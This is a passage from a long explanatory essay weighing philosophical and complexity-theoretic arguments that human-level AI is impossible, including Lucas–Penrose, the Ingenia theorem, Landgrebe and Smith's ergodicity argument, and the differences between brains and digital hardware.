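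We have good reasons to trust simple systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. But a system that captured everything a mathematician could establish might be as hard to understand as a neural network with a trillion weights, and she might not recognise it as a description of herself. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if I am a machine, I can't know which machine I am. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He believed the first, but he didn't think his theorem proved it.

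Lucas replied that a person who finds a contradiction in her beliefs gives something up, while an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. Inconsistent systems with the usual rules of logic can do so, but a program can also withdraw a statement when it detects a conflict. Penrose concedes that mathematicians make mistakes, and restricts the argument to what they accept as unassailably true after careful thought. Yet in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, had built arithmetic. Mathematicians can be very confident that their considered beliefs are consistent, but the argument works only if they know it with the certainty of a proof.

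In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gave a second version of his argument, which assumes we know that our own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that, under modest conditions, this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are computers. His reply is closely related to Löb's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise informally as showing that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness.

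The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a simpler example in 1962, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Other people can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas. Similarly, a person who can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true has outdone that machine on one statement, and another machine could do the same.

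### Fallible reasoners with proof checkers

An LLM doesn't fit the argument very well in any case. Lucas and Penrose compare a mathematician with a consistent system whose outputs are all theorems. The arithmetic inside an LLM follows exact rules, but the sentences it writes aren't theorems, and some of them contradict each other. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so it doesn't limit which true sentences an LLM might write. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that the theorems don't establish how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

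The Gödel argument fits an LLM better when the LLM is paired with proof software. Suppose an LLM guesses freely, but we count only the proofs that Lean, a proof-checking language, accepts. If Lean's underlying logic is consistent, the pair can never prove that logic's Gödel sentence. But a human mathematician whose proofs must pass the same check can't prove it either. To go further, she would have to argue from outside the system that its rules are trustworthy, and add a new axiom on that basis. An LLM can write out the same argument and propose the same axiom, and neither would have a proof that the axiom is safe.

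This limit also leaves a vast amount of mathematics within reach, including the open problems that models solved in 2026 with proofs that passed a checker. If the Lucas–Penrose argument were sound, it would show only that no program matches all of human mathematical ability. A program could still be better than any living mathematician at almost everything mathematicians do, and the argument would not affect whether it could write software or diagnose an illness.

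### A thinker with pencil and paper

A transformer's single pass has a fixed depth, but activity in the human brain feeds back into itself, so someone watching the cups can update a mental picture after every swap for as long as her attention lasts. Liu and Lee suggest that her eye movements help her do this, as a sort of "physical" chain of thought. But if she saw the whole list of swaps at once and had to answer within half a second, she would face a similar limit, because her neurons can fire only so many times in that period.

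People and models have much the same limits once both are allowed to write. Turing designed his machine in 1936 by analysing what a human clerk does when calculating on paper, so a person with enough paper can carry out any computation that a model with an unlimited chain of thought can. Both will run out of time on problems that need exponentially many steps. People do seem better at extending a method to longer cases, since a child who has learned to add three-digit numbers can usually add 30-digit numbers. She lines the digits up in columns, which serve much the same purpose as Kraus's signposts, but she may still get a carry wrong.

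She also can't know a stranger's birthday without having come across it, and will sometimes be wrong if she has to guess. If her thinking is computable, the diagonal argument and the halting problem apply to her as they do to a language model. Gödel's theorem does too if her mathematical reasoning is also consistent. Lucas and Penrose deny that her thinking is computable, but their argument depends on her knowing that her reasoning is consistent, and nobody has shown that she can know this.

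## Has anyone proved that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data or modelled at all?

A transformer that writes out its steps can in theory carry out any computation a person can, but somebody still has to find the right weights. Two teams claim to have proved that nobody will ever find weights that produce human-level intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human thought may well be computation, but that finding a program that behaves like a person would take an astronomical amount of time. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are too complex for anyone to model adequately with mathematics, by training or any other method.

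### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. She can collect examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a question with an answer. Her examples contain no errors, and she may use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists.

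Let s be a situation, written as a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. D is the probability distribution from which the examples come. In the problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, the engineer has a way of sampling from D and a limit K on the length of her program. With probability at least δ(n), she has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

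Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program responds as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random response would do so. The margin ε(n) and the success rate δ(n) can both be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would show ten of them in any given situation. A random response is then humanlike 1% of the time. If each situation is described in 100 bits and ε(n) is 1/n², the program's responses have to be humanlike only 1.01% of the time. The standard also allows Dr Ingenia to fail to find such a program in most of her attempts.

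The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is nevertheless intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them when n is 100, whereas one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Intractable problems can be easy when n is small, but they soon take too long to solve as n grows.

### From telling two cases apart to building a mind

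To prove the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. We must decide whether some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and we are promised that one of these is true.

A cipher shows why these cases may be hard to tell apart. Suppose y is one bit of the encrypted form of x. A short program that contains the secret key predicts y perfectly. To someone who has only the samples and can't break the cipher, the values of y look like coin tosses. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable in general, given the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

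The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k. A random response is now right half the time.
3. Run M several times on the samples, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that does noticeably better than half. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can do so.
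5. The best program's score therefore reveals which case we are in. Every step was fast, so we have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues think this refutes the claim that progress in machine learning will inevitably lead to AGI. They say any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" at best. In their view, such systems go wrong in exponentially many situations and seem humanlike only because people don't test them hard enough. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way of making the pieces and fitting them together would be a fast way of making the whole.

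### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the theorem and these conclusions: D stands for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and their appendix requires M to work "regardless of the distribution".

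The second step of the proof depends on this change. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance needn't have anything to do with people, so a method that had learned only human behaviour might be useless on them. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples. To show that human behaviour is one of them, van Rooij and colleagues would have to use some fact about human behaviour, and their proof doesn't use any.

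Guerzhoy illustrates this by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels such as "goldfish". If we call the photographs situations and the labels behaviours, the same proof would imply that learning to recognise ImageNet pictures is intractable. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to do it well. Guerzhoy's second example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet pictures have a limited size, while intractability is about what happens as n grows. The proof would apply equally to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is easy for pictures of any size.

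Intractability results usually describe the worst case. For example, nobody has a fast method that can tell, for every list of logical conditions, whether they can all be true together, but there is one for lists in which each condition mentions only two variables. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of words with no syntax.

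Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. But they also made her task harder by allowing her data to come from any distribution. The result isn't a lower bound without a proof that an arbitrary distribution is never harder to learn than the human one.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is close to arbitrary, since a person with pen and paper can follow any algorithm, including one that encrypts messages. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the person's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If they leave out a secret key that she used, no machine could learn to predict her messages, but neither could another person without the key, and we wouldn't call that person unintelligent.

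A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that lead a learner to try some patterns before others. The network that learned ImageNet had a design suited to pictures, which applied the same small detectors all over the image. A method could similarly be well suited to human behaviour even if it fails on most distributions. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know of such a method, or to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

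The paper claims that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to accept, because a language model predicting the next token of an unfamiliar text by a human author does far better than a random choice from 100,000 tokens. The theorem is about how the resources needed grow with n, so it is compatible with success at any particular length and can't show that a particular system has failed.

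### Evolution, children and copies of people

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues against appeals to intractability in general, on the grounds that some physical process produced brains. If no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident or the supposedly intractable problems have fast solutions. Guerzhoy finds the accident much harder to believe.

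Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had an easier job than Dr Ingenia. It didn't have to match an existing distribution of behaviour, because whatever behaviour it arrived at became human behaviour. This is a fair reply, but AI engineers can make it too. AI-by-Learning is a problem about copying human behaviour, and an engineer who wants an intelligent machine doesn't need to copy a person. When a developer rewards a model for correct proofs, for example, a correct proof that no human would have written is just as good.

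Children face a problem closer to Dr Ingenia's. A child sees and hears a limited number of examples and, within a few years, behaves much like the people around her. She can do this because she is born with good inductive biases, meaning a brain that suits the task. Engineers may never find biases as good as hers, but the Ingenia theorem gives us no reason to think that they can't.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against substituting AI systems for human subjects or for their own thinking. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that developers can never train AI systems sufficiently to reach human-level cognition, and that even astronomical resources won't get them close. She refers to the team's earlier research to support this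 claim. If she means the 2024 proof, Guerzhoy's objection applies to this claim too. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof.

Guest also argues in the same announcement that predicting what people will say doesn't by itself explain why they say it, just as people compiled accurate tide tables long before anyone knew what caused the tides. Guest's point is a good reason for psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. It doesn't count against the model's intelligence, since people were intelligent long before they had any theory of how their minds worked.

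### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith set out their argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) and defended it again in October 2026. They argue that a computer runs algorithms and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. They conclude that if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no computer, however fast, can reproduce what that system does.

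Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. The parts of a complex system depend on each other and on their context. The system exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium, and changes over time in ways that alter what it can do next. They count all organisms as complex systems, and say that human intelligence comes from one of them, the human body in its natural and social environment. They accept that scientists can model such systems partially and approximately, but deny that anyone can model them well enough to reproduce their behaviour as a whole.

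Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They argue that we can't obtain models of the mind, not that any part of it is beyond physics. They add that intelligence depends on the whole brain working together, because even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs it. But even if damaging one part of a machine stops it working, a different machine may still be able to replace it. Partial disturbances also don't always have such wide effects, since people with severe aphasia can often still solve mathematical problems.

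### Ergodicity

The mathematical part of the argument is about ergodicity. Let X(t) be a quantity that varies over time and partly by chance. The process is ergodic with respect to X if

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average over one history, followed for longer and longer, and the right side is the average over all the histories that might have happened. If we toss one fair coin a million times, or a million fair coins once each, we get heads about half the time. Coin tossing is therefore ergodic, and we can learn about all fair coins by watching one for long enough.

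Landgrebe and Smith give the example of water at rest in a bottle. Over a long enough time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so any of them can represent the rest. They say this stops being true if we heat or shake the bottle.

As a numerical example, they borrow a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round. The table gives wealth as a multiple of the original stake.

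| Rounds | Mean over all possible players | Player with as many wins as losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 |

After 100 rounds the mean wealth is about 131 times the stake, while the typical player has lost more than 99% of her money. Only about 14% of players win the 56 or more rounds needed to come out ahead. About one in 570 players wins 65 rounds or more, and this group holds more than nine-tenths of the expected wealth, so the mean is a very poor prediction of any one player's result.

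However, the rule of this gamble is easy to learn. If we record the factor by which a player's wealth changes in each round, we get a list of 1.5s and 0.6s, and after a few hundred rounds we can see that each comes up about half the time. From this we can calculate the chance of any outcome after any number of rounds, including everything in the table. The process is non-ergodic in wealth, but a learner can model it completely from the changes in wealth.

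An even simpler case also shows that being ergodic is different from being predictable. Someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the average over one history is all heads or all tails, while the average over both possible histories is half heads. Yet after a single toss we can predict all the others. Tossing a fair coin is ergodic, but we can never predict the next toss.

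Landgrebe and Smith respond that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, and that we can't conclude from it that non-ergodic phenomena have recurring patterns. That is true, but if some non-ergodic processes can be learned because they contain recurring patterns, then non-ergodicity alone doesn't rule out learning. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that human behaviour and its environment have too few recurring patterns to learn from, and language has a great many.

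### Training data and a changing world

The step from ergodicity to machine learning goes through a standard piece of statistics. During training, an algorithm minimises a model's average error on n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ measures how far apart they are. What matters in use is the expected error R(f) on new cases. Statisticians can prove that R̂ is a good estimate of R if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human intelligence, because people keep producing situations that were not in the old distribution. A low error in training then provides no guarantee about the future.

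They are right that there is no guarantee, but a model can still do well on a new distribution if the relationship between questions and answers stays the same while the questions change. Someone who has learned to add using shopping bills can also add up the distances between stars. The Othello network did something similar on a small scale when it still produced legal moves after an opening that was missing from its training data.

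Changes in distribution cause failures, such as the taxi network's trouble with closed streets. These failures are evidence that some networks learn the wrong things, and they give engineers a good reason to test networks under new conditions. An impossibility proof would have to show that every network fails in this way, whatever it has learned.

### Two theorems that don't show AGI is possible

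Landgrebe and Smith also reply to people who think that mathematics or physics guarantees the possibility of AGI. Some of these people rely on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and a team led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b),

where the matrices A and C and the vector b contain the weights, and σ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number. Provided σ is continuous and isn't a polynomial, such a network can match any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as we like, if the hidden layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the reasoning goes, some network can produce it.

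Landgrebe and Smith find three weaknesses in this argument. The theorem shows that the right weights exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. It covers only a bounded region of inputs, whereas people keep meeting situations outside the range of their previous experience. And it assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate, which they doubt is true of human behaviour. The first weakness is enough to defeat the argument. For example, some network outputs next week's winning lottery numbers, but the theorem doesn't help us find it.

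Another argument starts from physics. According to the original Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger claim, now often called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. His universal computer was a quantum computer, because an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate one.

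Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture, and argue in their book that modern physics doesn't support it. They also say the principle wouldn't help anyone build the simulation. To calculate how a quantum system changes over time, we need its exact starting state and its Hamiltonian, which describes the energies and interactions of its parts. For a brain, this would mean specifying about 10^26 interacting particles, along with everything around them. Nobody has such a description or any way to make the measurements it would require.

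Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment. But a living brain is also a non-ergodic system with only one history, and it can't predict its environment in that sense either. These limits therefore give us little reason to call a simulated brain unintelligent if it does everything the original would have done.

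These replies succeed against anyone who treats the theorem or the principle as proof that AGI is achievable. They also make the book's thesis look different, because Landgrebe and Smith now say only that we can't get to know a complex system's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if we did. They call their claim one of "in-practice unobtainability" and consider it compatible with a brain being possible to simulate in principle.

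### Practical and logical impossibility

Rapaport's reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), centres on the distinction between what we can't do yet and what nobody could ever do. In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith defined mathematical impossibility as nobody being able to find a solution, for reasons of mathematics alone, with Turing's halting problem as an example. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, but he finds many statements that no "known" or "existing" type of mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves open what mathematicians might discover later.

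Landgrebe and Smith had considered this possibility. They answered that it would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled out such an advance. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also notes that Stefan Thurner and his co-authors, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite as experts on complex systems, reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as algorithmic.

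Rapaport's other main objection is to the premise that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. He distinguishes emulation from simulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates the other if it also goes through the same internal steps. He says AI researchers mostly want simulation, and that even this is more than they need. People differ widely in intelligence, so a machine would only have to fall within the human range, without matching any particular person.

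The difference matters for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the errors of an approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. Many such systems do behave like this. If we start a weather simulation from slightly wrong measurements, after a few weeks it will have storms in the wrong places, but the storms will still be realistic. Similarly, an approximate model of a person's brain might soon stop predicting what that person will say, yet go on saying sensible things. An intelligent machine has to be sensible, but it doesn't have to match a particular person the way a forecast has to match the actual weather.

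Rapaport also asks why a machine would have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport suggests asking whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. An engineer who wrote to him made a similar point about a glass of water, which is also a complex system. Engineers never have a perfect model of how water moves, so they find out how accurate the model has to be for the job and design for that.

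Landgrebe and Smith could reply that no approximate model will ever be accurate enough for intelligence. That may be true, but they would need to say how much accuracy intelligence requires and show that no model can achieve it. In their book and their 2026 paper, they argue only that complete accuracy is impossible.

### How do brains cope?

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. This is a reasonable description of something people do well, but we usually do have general preparation. A doctor may never have seen a new patient's exact combination of symptoms, but she has spent years learning how hearts and lungs work, and the new patient's work in much the same way.

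Evolution shaped her brain in response to earlier environments, and she filled it with her own experience. If the world had too few stable patterns for past data to be useful in new situations, neither evolution nor experience would have helped her. If it has enough, a machine that learns from data might be able to use them too. Rapaport makes a related point, borrowed from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, that all thinking depends on partial models. A creature that took account of everything in its environment would be too overwhelmed to act.

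So Landgrebe and Smith need a difference between brains and machines, and the complexity of the world can't provide it because both have to deal with the same world. They could say that brains cope through some physical process that training will never find, and not through models. That view is possible, but the argument would then depend on that process and on why no machine could have an equivalent, rather than on ergodicity.

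Their one suggestion, in the second edition of the book, is practical intelligence, the know-how that guides most of what we do without our being conscious of it. They claim that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Some skills do leave few records. But people's knowledge of grammar is also largely unconscious, and most speakers can't state the rules they follow. Language models learned to write grammatically from the sentences people produced, without anyone having to write down the rules.

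### Sequences that were not in the training data

Unlike most people who argue for a limit in principle, Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction. They expect models to fail on test data that is constantly renewed, kept out of training and hard to optimise for, because, they argue, models can't cope with token sequences absent from their training material. They say the puzzle experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* already make this obvious.

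Taken literally, the prediction is false. Almost every long message sent to a chatbot is a sequence of tokens that nobody has written before, and models handle most of them well. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to prevent contamination. They also say that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

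They may mean unfamiliar kinds of sequence, not just new sequences. The puzzle experiments give this some support, since familiarity seemed to make a large difference to the models of early 2025. But the proofs models found in 2026 were not in their training data, and proving an open problem usually takes more than varying a familiar example.

Landgrebe and Smith could make a good reply. They would call mathematics a logic system, with explicit and unchanging rules, and they never said that machines would fail at such systems. Their claim was about open-ended situations in which people's intentions and the context keep shifting, and their main example was conversation. They wrote in their 2022 book, as quoted by Rapaport, that it was "impossible to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" for a network whose responses would suit any conversation as a whole.

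Developers collected a gigantic amount of data anyway, and within three years GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test. Five minutes is much shorter than a friendship or a months-long negotiation, so Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that models will fail at longer and less predictable exchanges. The models' shorter time horizons in real work fit their view better than the Turing test result does. Their prediction would be much easier to test if they said how long and how unpredictable an exchange would have to be for every model to fail at it.

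## Does the difference between digital hardware and a brain rule out intelligence?

If brains cope with an unpredictable world through some physical process that computers lack, that process should be among the many differences between living tissue and chips. But a quartz watch and a pendulum clock have almost no parts in common, and both keep time. A difference rules out intelligence only if it means that chips lack something intelligence needs, and many arguments from hardware show only that a difference exists.

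### Brains and chips compared

| | Chips running a language model | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A clock that ticks more than a billion times a second | No central clock, and neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second |
| Signals | Two ranges of voltage, read as 0 and 1 | All-or-none spikes, along with voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously |
| Memory | Mostly separate from the processors, which have to fetch the weights | Synapses, the connections between neurons, both store what we learn and process signals |
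| Wiring | Fixed at the factory, with most gates feeding only a few others | About 86 billion neurons, many with thousands of connections that change over time |
| Noise | Errors are extremely rare | Synapses often fail to pass on a spike |
| Power | About 1,000 watts for a leading AI chip, and megawatts for a large cluster | About 20 watts |

Several of these differences affect how a machine gets its results more than which results it can get. The clock keeps the steps of a calculation in order by making each part of a chip wait until the voltages around it have settled, but engineers have also built digital chips without one. Keeping the weights in a separate memory slows the machine and uses more energy, because the processors have to fetch them repeatedly as the model writes, but it doesn't change the weights. Neurons are millions of times slower than transistors, and the brain makes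 up for this by using a great many neurons at once.

The most striking difference is in power. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) quotes an estimate of about 17 watts for a brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, roughly 120,000 times as much. But a cluster can serve many people at once. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for about 43 seconds. A person would have taken longer than that to answer many of those prompts.

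Training takes much more energy. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, if we assume it draws 20 watts throughout. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours to train, about 370 times as much, and later models have taken far more.

### Imitating a single neuron

The units in an artificial neural network are much simpler than the neurons they are named after. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) traces this design to the perceptron, a 1950s model of the neuron. Neuroscientists have learned a lot about real neurons since then.

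To measure the gap, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a rat's pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. An earlier version of the study, posted in 2020, describes the method. The simulated cell received random patterns of spikes through synapses all over its dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. The network received the same spikes and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would fire. It needed between five and eight layers to do this accurately.

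For comparison, they imitated a textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. A network with a single hidden unit could do that. For the realistic cell, they settled on a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which predicted the cell's spikes very well and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in its voltage. The extra complexity came mainly from NMDA receptors. Their response to a signal depends on the local voltage, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch affect each other.

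The size of the imitation depends partly on its design, although this result has encouraged the idea that every neuron is itself a deep network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same cell with a network that needed far fewer parameters and carried information forward in a set of slowly fading memories, as neurons seem to do. The last column of the table multiplies each figure by 86 billion, as if every neuron in the brain were a pyramidal cell with its own imitation.

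| Type of network | Parameters for one cell | Parameters for 86 billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Layered network of the 2021 study | About 10 million | About 9 × 10^17 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | About 2 × 10^16 |
| Fading-memory network | 53,000 | About 5 × 10^15 |
| Fading-memory network that first sums inputs by branch | 8,000 | About 7 × 10^14 |

The number of parameters for the same cell fell by a factor of more than 1,000 in about two years. Even the lowest total is hundreds of times the size of a model with a trillion weights. But that total is probably much too high for a whole brain, because most of our neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that are simpler than pyramidal cells.

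These studies are good evidence that one artificial unit isn't equivalent to one neuron, so comparing the number of weights in a model with the number of synapses in a brain doesn't tell us much. But in the same studies, digital networks reproduced what a neuron does, or at least what a detailed model of one does. A living cell may do more, since the experiments didn't test how neurons change as they learn, or how they respond to hormones and other chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue.

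### Moving a computation, moving a mechanism

Substrate independence is the claim that the same thinking could run on different materials. Much of its appeal comes from computers, which engineers have built from gears, relays and transistors. *Microfluidic Bubble Logic* describes AND, OR and NOT gates made with bubbles in tiny channels of fluid. Each bubble stands for a bit, and the gates work because bubbles affect each other's movement as they pass. These gates are enough for any digital computation, so with enough channels and time they could run a language model.

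If thinking is a digital computation, then bubbles arranged to carry out the same computation could think too. Chirimuuta objects that we know the material doesn't matter in computers because engineers designed them that way. An engineer starts with an abstract scheme of 0s and 1s and then builds hardware to match, so a description that ignores the material leaves out nothing that matters to the result. Neuroscientists instead start with a brain and ignore most of its details to get a manageable model. Being able to describe a brain this abstractly doesn't show that the description captures everything the brain does.

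Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives an example from silicon in which the material did matter. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips whose circuits can be rearranged. Some of the evolved circuits relied on accidental features of the chip, such as a component's distance from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Such a design might stop working if it were moved to another chip.

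Thompson's best-known circuit told two tones apart. Nobody could have copied its mechanism into bubbles, but any competent engineer could have built an ordinary circuit to distinguish the same tones. A mechanism can therefore depend on its material even if the task doesn't. Evolution may well have built brains the way Thompson built his circuits, but to conclude that this limits machine intelligence, we would have to show that thinking, unlike telling tones apart, requires one particular mechanism.

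### Causal powers and living matter

Searle defended the Chinese room by claiming that brains have causal powers that no program can provide. To turn this into an argument against chips, we would need to identify those powers and explain why chips lack them. Even then, the conclusion would be about understanding in Searle's sense, not about what a machine can do.

Seth defends a more developed view, biological naturalism, on which only living things can be conscious. A blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, reports a useful summary of his arguments by the philosopher Leonard Dung:

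1. There is some feature, F, that only living systems can have.
2. Consciousness requires F.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

Seth suggests several candidates for F, such as the way living cells maintain themselves, electrical fields in cells, and forms of computation that can't be separated from their material. Dung replies that Seth gives no reason to think consciousness requires any of them. Other critics point out that many of these features are just as active in dreamless sleep. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) argues that a simulated process may differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary.

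The conclusion is only about consciousness, as it usually is in this dispute. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026), for example, describes biological naturalism and functionalism as rival theories of consciousness. To get a conclusion about intelligence, we would have to either replace the second premise with "intelligence requires F" and defend that, or add a premise that nothing can be intelligent without being conscious. Seth doesn't accept the added premise. He adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and says that a system could in principle be intelligent without experiencing anything.

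Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes two ways biology might matter to the mind. Ned Block thinks biology may contribute something beyond what it does for the brain's functioning. If so, a machine could work exactly as a brain does and still lack that contribution, but we could never expect it to fail at a task for that reason. The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks biology matters because only living material can perform some of the functions that minds depend on. Her view could matter for intelligence, because a machine that can't perform a function may also be unable to do what depends on it.

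Seth briefly considers whether some kinds of intelligence depend on patterns of activity found only in living things. Even if they do, a good enough simulation might still have the same abilities, since intelligence is about what a system does. He also suggests, more provocatively, that some of these patterns might never be possible to simulate, but he doesn't identify an ability that depends on such a pattern. Until someone does, this is only a hypothesis about where machines might fail.

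Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) propose biological computationalism, a position between functionalism and biological naturalism. They hold that brains compute, but differently from digital computers, and they sum up the difference by saying that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate". According to Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, which summarises their paper, biological computation has three characteristics. It mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It has no clean boundary between software and hardware, so a change in an ion channel can be a change in the computation itself. Finally, the need to save energy shapes the whole process, including how a brain learns and what it can represent.

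In one sense this is true of a computer as well. A running program is a pattern of voltages in particular transistors, and loading a different program changes that pattern. A computer differs from a brain in that we can reset it in seconds and reproduce its pattern on another machine. It is hard to see why this convenience would prevent a machine from being intelligent.

Milinkovic and Aru conclude that if consciousness or "mind-like cognition" depends on this kind of computation, then a machine would need it too, though not necessarily in living cells. They give reasons to think that brains compute this way, but facts about brains alone can't establish that thinking requires it. They also accept that digital systems can become more capable, so they don't predict a limit on performance.

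### Energy and evolution

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued against substrate independence in 2022, pointing out that theories of computation usually ignore energy. He reasoned that all real information processing requires energy and that energy use depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material too and substrate independence is false.

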